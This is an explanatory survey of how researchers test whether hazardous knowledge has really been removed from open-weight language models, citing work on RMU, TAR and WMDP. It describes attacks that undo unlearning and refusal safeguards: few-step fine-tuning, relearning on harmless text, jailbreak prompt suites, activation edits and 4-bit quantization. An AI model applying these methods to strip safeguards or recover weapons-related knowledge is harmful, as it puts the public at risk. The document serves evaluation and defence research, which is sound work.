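# Choosing threat models for capability removal in open-weight models

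## What is a threat model for a removed capability?

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some of what a model learns in training could help people do great harm, and the usual worry is knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Capability removal is any attempt to produce a model without such knowledge or skills, either by removing them with further training or by keeping the relevant documents out of the training data.

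A threat model describes an attacker's access, data, compute, skill and goal. Security researchers state one before they test anything, because whether an attempt to remove a capability worked depends on what the tester lets an attacker do. A model that does no better than chance on dangerous questions may answer them well again after a little further training.

### What releasing the weights changes

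A company that serves a model over the internet can use defences outside the model, such as filtering inputs and outputs, checking who its customers are, and monitoring for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what happens to these defences once the weights are released. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters with no effort, and nobody can monitor what the copy does. The developer also can't take the model back. When outsiders found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. It can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work if OpenAI took down the download page.

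The only protection left is in the weights themselves, and the attacker has those too. The main way to change them is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. In each training step, the trainer runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains only small matrices added alongside. Tamper resistance is how much of this modification a safeguard can withstand.

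Casper et al. concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A claim that a capability has been removed must therefore specify how much fine-tuning it covers, and by what attacker, before anyone can check it.

### Three safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training is the most common of these safeguards. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer them. Refusal training is also easy to undo. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) cites work in which a few steps of fine-tuning, or the deletion of some neurons, removed the refusals.

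In unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further to erase chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that even if a user gets past the refusals with a cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak), the dangerous knowledge is no longer in the model. They were thinking mainly of closed models, whose provider would run the unlearning before serving the model to the public. Much of the later dispute comes from applying the same method to open-weight models.

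In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents on a topic from the training data so that the model never learns it. Li and colleagues doubted that this would hold, since users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, thought it impractical to filter and then repeat pretraining on datasets of today's size. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the data and pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on it, with filtering that used less than 1% of the training compute. They reported that the models resisted far longer fine-tuning than unlearned models had. The drawback is that a developer has to choose the topics before training starts, and may learn only at the end of a long run that the filter missed something.

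### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is suppressed if it is still in the weights but the model no longer shows it, and removed if it is no longer in the weights. The two can look identical from the outside, so the difference needs a sharper definition, which Deeb and Roger provide.

Suppose a model learned a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the training documents would have said so. If unlearning truly removed the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between these two histories. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means that the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, so nobody could learn anything about the answer from the unlearned weights, however long they studied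 them.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so testers attack the model and check what they can recover. If an attack recovers answers that the attacker did not supply and nobody could have guessed, the knowledge was still in the model, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Deeb and Roger's test trains the model on some of the removed facts and scores it on others that are independent of them. This test is stricter, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

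An older yardstick is a reference model, one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that researchers call this the "gold standard", and keep the quotation marks on purpose. A developer can delete a particular paper from a dataset. There is no entry to delete for a general idea such as how to make a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many innocent sources. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, press the same worry about unlearning: a model may rebuild a lost capability out of harmless knowledge that it was allowed to keep. (Cooper and colleagues use "suppression" a little differently, for anything that keeps content out of a model's outputs, filters outside the model included.)

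### How two unlearning methods work

The two methods that come up most often in later tests both need two sets of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set holds data on which performance should stay the same. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers in the PubMed database and their cybersecurity forget set from material on GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the benchmark's papers with Wikitext.

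Gradient difference is the simpler method. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimising

total loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss),

where α sets how much the retained material counts. With α at zero the method becomes plain gradient ascent, and nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model.

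RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers passed from each layer to the next, rather than its predictions. Li and colleagues choose one random direction **u** at the start and keep it fixed. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the forget set, training penalises the squared distance between the activations at a chosen layer ℓ and the point c·**u**, where c is a scaling factor. For every token in the retain set, it penalises the squared distance from the original model's activations. The total is again the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, but without the minus sign, because training now lowers the forget loss. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, explains that if all forget-set tokens land on the same point, the later layers receive the same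 input whatever the question was about and can no longer give different answers. But RMU changes the weights of only three layers, ℓ and the two before it. Everything stored elsewhere in the network is unchanged, which is a reason to suspect that some of the knowledge survives.

Li and colleagues measured the result on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which they built for the purpose. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a successful removal should lower a model's score to about that level. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model needs some knowledge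 to avoid the right answer so reliably. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell a long way, which the average doesn't show. Li and colleagues blame the retain set, Wikitext, because it contains nothing to help RMU distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology. WMDP has weaknesses too, including that a model can beat chance by using cues in the answer options. More important for now, the 31.2% comes from a question-answering test that assumes an adversary who reaches the model through an API (an online interface) and receives only its output tokens and their scores.

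### The five parts

The attacker's access is the part of a threat model that most changes the verdict. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) let their attacker alter the same RMU model's weights and interfere with its activations while it ran. They also gave the attacker the original model from before the unlearning, or an equivalent. They acknowledge that RMU's designers had assumed much less access. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read and alter it. If the developer published only the unlearned version, the copy of the original is the only thing this attacker has that a downloader would not.

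Data means the examples that the attacker can train on. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The source matters at least as much as the number, because an attacker who holds the forget set already has the papers that the developer wanted the model to forget, while anyone can get text from Wikipedia.

Compute is the easiest part of a threat model to state, but papers vary most in how they state it, using steps, tokens, hours or money. The long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

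An attacker's skill is harder to specify, and many papers leave it implicit. GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, had failed against RMU in earlier tests. Łucki and colleagues adapted it to how RMU works, and the new version recovered much of the lost score. A tester who runs only the standard version implicitly assumes that attackers won't adapt the tools they download.

A threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. Qi and colleagues examined two defences designed to stop attackers with different goals. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues (2024), is meant to stop someone who wants the model to comply with harmful requests. The main version of Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), is meant to stop someone who wants to restore the model's weapons knowledge. An attacker usually also wants a model that still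 works, so *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for refusal safeguards, counts an attack as successful only if the model's general abilities largely survive it. A safeguard can also be weakened by someone with no hostile goal, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents. Qi and colleagues treat this as an average-case safety problem and the determined adversary as a worst-case security problem. A defence that solves the first may give no protection against the second.

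### What a bounded claim looks like

Qi and colleagues use residential safes as an example of how to claim protection without overclaiming. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), the TL-15 test attacks only the door and front face. The rating is therefore limited to a given attacker skill, set of tools, time and point of entry, and doesn't cover longer attacks or attacks through the back wall.

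The claims for TAR and RepNoise have roughly this form. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR claimed resistance to fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests against 28 simulated attackers, most of them variations on fine-tuning and some using LoRA. RepNoise claimed, also by their account, that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, within a stated range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Neither claim covers pruning, the deletion of selected weights. Neither claim held up, as Qi and colleagues got past both defences with small changes to the original tests. But they could check the claims only because the claims were written down.

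The comparison with safes makes the defender's position look better than it is in one respect. Fifteen minutes of resistance helps the owner of a safe because an alarm may bring someone in that time. A person with a downloaded model faces no such interruption and can work for months, start again from a fresh copy after every failure, and then post the unlocked version for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A figure such as 5,000 steps therefore measures work that perhaps only one person has to do, and only once.

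### How far published tests differ

Most developers of leading open-weight models don't state such a figure. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in most of the technical reports they checked, and knew of one frontier model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most of the evidence comes from academic papers, which assume very different attackers.

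Deeb and Roger sort threat models into three groups. The first assumes ordinary use: people prompt the model directly, and the tester counts how often it accidentally reveals the removed information. The second assumes a relearning attack, in which someone with limited computing resources tries to make the model useful again at the unlearned task. The tester measures how many training steps or examples this takes. The third assumes attacks that require no knowledge of the removed information, such as jailbreaks or steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. The tester wants to know whether the information is still in the weights for somebody to find.

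Fine-tuning appears under both of the last two headings, which causes much confusion. A hundred steps on examples that contain the answers will raise almost any model's score, and this measures how much training it takes to teach the answers. If the score also rises after training on examples without the answers, then the answers must have come from the weights or from better guessing, which a careful tester has to rule out. Deeb and Roger add that the amount of training is hard to interpret on its own. Nobody can say whether regaining a skill in 200 steps is fast without knowing how long a model that never had the skill would take to learn it.

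Attacks vary even more in size than in purpose. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) lists the largest fine-tuning runs in earlier papers that tried to get dual-use biology knowledge (useful for both medicine and weapons) out of language models with at least a billion parameters. Hu and colleagues (2024), Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) and Fan and colleagues (2025) used at most 20 examples and 20 steps. Che and colleagues (2025), Qian and colleagues (2025) and Muhamed and colleagues (2025) ran larger attacks, and the papers on TAR used tens of thousands of examples. The last column below multiplies steps by batch size to give a rough upper limit on the number of examples the model processed, counting repeats.

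| Test | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
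| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

These are the largest budgets anyone tried, and attacks sometimes needed far less. Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps, although ten examples were enough to restore most of what RMU had removed. Qi and colleagues also continued some runs well past the point of success. The columns record separate maxima, so the figures in a row may come from different runs. At least one entry is questionable, since the table lists 500 steps for Tamirisa and colleagues, while Qi and colleagues report a claim of 5,000.

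Even so, the largest attack in the table is some 5,000 times the size of the smallest, so the two support different conclusions. If a capability comes back after 8 steps, the removal has failed and no larger test is needed. But surviving 8 steps shows very little, because an attacker with the weights has no reason to stop there. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survived thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. The best result Casper and colleagues knew of from tests by people other than the designers was several hundred steps.

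## What can prompting and other training-free tests establish?

The weakest attacker in the literature can only write prompts and does not change the model's weights. A somewhat stronger attacker modifies the model without training it, by altering its activations or storing its weights at lower precision. Prompting is most of what an attacker can do to a model behind an API, so prompting tests support stronger conclusions about such a model than about one that anyone can download.

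### Rephrasing, translation and hints

The simplest tests require only a chat window. The tester rephrases the question, translates it into another language, or puts related text before it.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues ran an early set of these tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). None of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had tried jailbreaks or other languages. They tested the model from Eldan and Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on text that replaced details specific to the Harry Potter books with generic ones. When asked who Harry Potter was, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 rate how well each model continued passages about the books, and the fine-tuned model's "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original's.

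Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not close the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Two jailbreak prompts, the opening lines of the first book, and a short summary each raised familiarity modestly. Lynch and colleagues saw the biggest change when they replaced the familiarity measure. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia, and the gap mostly disappeared on two-option questions, so ordinary questions were enough to show that the model still knew the answers. They suspect that the familiarity measure overstated the unlearning because it rewards the books' special vocabulary, which the training had taught the model to avoid.

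Later tests found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) exposed supposedly unlearned information by making small, harmless changes to several popular benchmarks, and in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), filler text before the question was enough to restore capabilities. But *BLADE* (2026) ranks unlearning methods on paraphrased and altered questions much as the standard scores do.

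### Eight kinds of attack on facts about invented authors

TOFU is a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The tester teaches a model all the answers and then has it unlearn some of them, so the tester knows where the model learned them. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026) did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They used four methods to remove two of the invented authors, whose 40 questions made up the forget set. One method was RMU. The other three, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, train the model to disfavour the answers in the forget set.

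The unlearning had mostly worked by the benchmark's usual measure, forget quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a reference model that never saw them. Values near 1 are best. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model write prompts and revise the ones that failed. The prompts fell into eight suites: role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, direct rewording, hypothetical framing, multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning and sentence completion. On average the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model with no unlearning.

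Among the suites, multiple choice had the lowest success rates, at 45% to 70%, while sentence completion reached 95% against RMU. But even direct rewording, which is hardly an attack, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The gap may therefore come more from the difference between two measures, one comparing statistical behaviour and the other checking what the model writes, than from the difference between innocent and hostile prompts.

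The success rates are also probably too high. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. When a person checked ten responses, three of the judge's verdicts were wrong, two of them false positives. Some answers are also easy to guess. The main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen the benchmark might give the same answer, and the published comparison includes no attack score for such a model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), which applies automated prompting to the Harry Potter case, does include a model pretrained without the books.

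Translation again recovered little. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven languages and counted leaks in 33 of 1,116 responses, or 2.95%. The leak rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They measured leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, so the figure is not comparable with the attack rates. Their table also has no score for the original model on the translated questions. Still, the result fits with the Harry Potter tests.

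### Automated prompts and human testers against RMU

Automated attacks search for a string of text that makes the model answer. Some need only the model's replies. Others, such as GCG, need the weights to compute gradients, which show how the model's loss would change if the attacker swapped one token for another.

Li and colleagues ran the early test in which GCG failed against RMU. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) describes their experiment as qualitative and attributes the failure to RMU giving all hazardous text much the same activations. The later layers' output then no longer depends on the tokens, so the gradients contain no information about which token GCG should try next. This explains why the search failed, but it is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

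Human testers got past RMU more often than the standard automated attacks did. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), some of the WMDP team applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrote 43 of the WMDP biology questions as open-ended ones, and gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 hours in total. The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best of six automated attacks, and 25.6 points above that of all six combined. Six in seven of their successes took more than one turn.

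The comparison is imperfect because the testers could choose their questions and take as long as they liked, while the automated attacks ran with default settings and had a single turn. But the testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so they were unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves. Li, Han and colleagues think specialists might have recovered more.

The newest automated tests still recover little knowledge from models unlearned with RMU. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) took the best result from several jailbreak methods on the WMDP biology questions. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO scored almost the same before any attack (25.0% and 26.1%), but the attacks raised RMU's score to only 28.1% and SimNPO's to 60.1%. On Zephyr-7B, RMU's score rose from 31.7% to 36.4%, even though the attacks included the adapted version of GCG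 that Łucki and colleagues had used with much more success.

Part of RMU's resistance on Llama-3-8B comes from general damage to the model. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.1% to 40.2%, and its score on safe biology questions close to the forbidden topics fell from 100% to 26%. In the cybersecurity version, no jailbreak raised RMU's score above 26.6%, but its MMLU score was 23.0%, which is no better than guessing. A prompt can't recover hazardous knowledge from a model that has lost the ability to answer questions, so testers can't learn from the failure whether the knowledge was removed. RMU did little general damage to Zephyr-7B, so the result on that model is better evidence of resistance to prompts.

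### Working below the level of words

An attacker with the weights can edit the numbers a model computes from a prompt, as well as the prompt itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it, and the attacker can change the embeddings or the activations in later layers. The edited values need not match any text that a person could type.

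Reading a model's activations can be informative. Lynch and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to pick out the correct answer from these activations. On easy questions about Harry Potter, the probes did as well with the unlearned model as with the original.

Tests that alter the inputs freely give less reliable evidence of what a model retains, because an attacker who adjusts the input until a known answer comes out may have supplied that answer through the input. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks that optimise artificial embeddings until the model produces a target text could elicit any information, whichever unlearning method the developer had used.

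Ordinary prompts have the same problem in a milder form. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a single multi-turn exchange fully undid SimNPO on TOFU but reintroduced some of the forgotten material. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated method because its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers. One safeguard is to require the same alteration to work on many questions, including some not used in the search, because it is then unlikely to contain the individual answers.

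### Undoing unlearning by accident

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so a model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. People routinely quantize models they download, without trying to recover removed knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can undo unlearning. They tested unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When the method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization to 4 bits, they had 83%. Quantization to 8 bits changed little.

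The cause is rounding. With *N* bits, simple quantization replaces a weight *w* by

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits the rounding step is 25, so a weight of 3 before unlearning and 7 after it both round to zero, and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the two values remain distinct. Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly because developers use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. MUSE uses a rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama-3-8B. After coarse rounding, the unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original.

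In one test, Zhang and colleagues quantized an unlearned model to 4 bits, and its score for continuing passages from the novels word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6. The quantized original model scored 85.3. Quantization did not create this knowledge, because a reference model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Their test of RMU is harder to interpret because that model had already lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep at full precision. Quantization restored both that knowledge and the knowledge RMU was supposed to remove.

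Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to use a higher learning rate but update only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material. It largely stopped the recovery, though in one case the model's score on a test of truthfulness collapsed from 35.1 to 0.2. Others have since done better:

- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in LoRA matrices, which makes them large enough to survive rounding. On MUSE, forgetting held at 4 bits, and usefulness improved by up to 7.9 points over full fine-tuning.
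- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation at 4 bits. The score for knowledge of the news articles did rise by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but a quantized model that had never trained on the articles scored 35.4.
- *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting on WMDP survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, with some loss of general performance at 4 bits.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adapts the quantization as well as the unlearning. This helps a developer who publishes a quantized model, but a user who starts from the full-precision weights may quantize them differently.

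Developers can test whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge, and they can often fix the problem if it does. Passing the test shows that unlearning changed the weights enough for its effect to survive rounding, but not that it removed the knowledge from them.

### Does resistance to tampering predict resistance to prompts?

Testers can't try every prompt, so they would like another measurement that warns of prompts nobody has found yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks that alter the model could provide this warning. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints during training for each method, and added one public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

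Each model faced five prompt attacks, four automated and one written by hand, and six tampering attacks. Two tampering attacks perturbed embeddings or activations, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, using LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best model from each method. The last column gives scores on a separate conversation test, with a maximum of 1.

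| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM (training to imitate a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
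| Representation Rerouting (redirecting activations on the topic) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J (projecting activations to disrupt the topic) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Testing with prompts alone can make capability removal look more robust than it is. With Representation Rerouting, the best of the five prompt attacks raised the model's score by two percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. TAR was the most resistant, but Che and colleagues give this result little weight because their TAR models often had trouble writing fluently.

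The success of tampering attacks predicts the success of prompt attacks to some extent. Disturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all tended to work best on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack on 60 of the 65, which the UK AI Security Institute contributed and the people building the defences had not seen. The success of pruning and of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still correlated with the success of this private attack, though less strongly.

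Tampering attacks improved the predictions modestly. Prompt attacks already predict one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, including tampering attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, but it did not consistently help predict the average result. Tampering results on WMDP also did little to predict scores on a different biology evaluation from the Institute. The 65 models also have limited variety, because they all descend from one base model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs.

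For open-weight models, the more important result is how little fine-tuning was needed. Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer steps undid every method that had left the model useful, recovering more than 30 percentage points, though their appendix also lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Those examples came from the non-hazardous biology papers in the retain set.

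### What success and failure prove

One successful prompt is enough to refute a claim of removal, as long as the answer was neither in the prompt nor easy to guess. Failing to find one proves much less, because the tester may have missed the right prompt, the search may have had no useful gradients to follow, or the unlearning may have broken the model. If a long and varied search fails, that is still useful evidence for a closed model, whose attackers face the same limits as the tester, but less so for an open-weight model, whose attackers can also change the weights. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that on TOFU, relearning attacks are substantially more aggressive than prompts. They don't necessarily take more compute, either. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model to develop an attack, while fine-tuning took 16 or fewer,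 each with a backward pass to update the weights.

Training-free attacks are still worth running on a model built to withstand fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two such safeguards without training, though their result concerns refusal, not capability removal. But a developer who wants to claim that a capability is gone from an open-weight model has to let the tester train the model.

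## What does fine-tuning on a few examples show?

Few-shot relearning is the smallest test that involves training the model. The tester scores an unlearned model on the forgotten material, fine-tunes it briefly on a small set of texts, and scores it again. The fine-tuning is ordinary and does not target the unlearning.

Papers report the results in different units, so it helps to work out how much of the lost score comes back:

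share recovered = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).

If most of the score returns within a few dozen fine-tuning steps, the unlearning probably only suppressed the knowledge. But this conclusion holds only if the training texts didn't supply the answers, so the choice of text matters as much as the length of training.

### What the attacker trains on

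The assumption most generous to the attacker is that they hold part of the forget set. This can easily invalidate the test, because the retraining data may contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that Lynch and colleagues retrained their model on the first three Harry Potter books and then tested it on some questions that those books answer.

A more realistic attacker has only public text on related subjects, such as a health agency's page about types of influenza. Under the strictest assumption, the attacker has only text unrelated to the removed knowledge. Benign relearning is researchers' term for the return of removed knowledge after training on harmless text, related or not.

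Hu and colleagues tested the first two assumptions. Their attacker has access to the unlearned model, but not to the original model or the complete forget set. The attacker doesn't need the weights if a company offers fine-tuning through an API, so the test also applies to some closed models.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then unlearned this material with Eldan and Russinovich's method. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on other parts of the forget set, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". A similar experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, recovered book titles that were not in the relearning text. In both experiments,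 the relearning attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

The researchers tried to restore hazardous knowledge using only public text. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model use the articles to write paragraphs of general background. They checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a second language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 5.2 after relearning from the paragraphs, so it recovered 83% of the lost score. Two other unlearning methods gave almost the same result.

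These grades probably overstate how much knowledge the model recovered. The grader rated replies on quality and relevance, and gradient ascent had left the model writing broken sentences. Training on any fluent text might have repaired the sentences and raised the grades, whether or not the model recovered the facts.

This objection is weaker against another of their experiments, in which the model had to continue passages from a Harry Potter novel word for word. After the model was fine-tuned on generic facts about the three main characters, its continuations matched the book much more closely. The facts contained none of the book's text, so the wording must have come from the weights.

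### Ten examples against RMU

Łucki and colleagues measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, where fluency doesn't affect the score. They fine-tuned with LoRA and went through each training set three times, one example at a time, so ten examples meant 30 steps. They tested RMU and NPO, with DPO, a standard form of refusal training, as a comparison. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

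| Method | Before the attack | After 10 retain-set examples | Share recovered | After 5 forget-set examples | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 62.4% | 94% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 47.4% | 51% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 57.3% | 81% |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely. The ten-example attack lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than two percentage points, so the attacker also kept a working model.

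The result is hard to explain as new learning. Ten texts can't teach the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, especially when the texts come from a collection designed to be separate from the forget set. RMU also hadn't destroyed the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since its MMLU score had barely fallen. Fine-tuning undid RMU more completely than it undid DPO, even though RMU was meant to erase knowledge and DPO was meant only to make the model refuse.

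But Łucki and colleagues are a little generous in calling these ten examples "unrelated". The examples came from a biology collection distributed with WMDP, not from the Wikipedia text that RMU's designers used as their retain set. One paper in the collection, for instance, is about treating a rare leukaemia, which is harmless and easy to find but still biomedical.

The result for RMU also depended on the scoring method. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material, so a tester who looked only at written completions might have concluded that RMU had resisted relearning. Relearning also worked much better when the researchers knew which layer RMU had altered.

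### A control that never saw the data

Improvement after relearning proves that unlearning failed only if a model without the knowledge would not have improved in the same way. The direct check is to train such a model and run the same relearning attack on it. Training language models from scratch is expensive, so *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) retrained small image classifiers instead.

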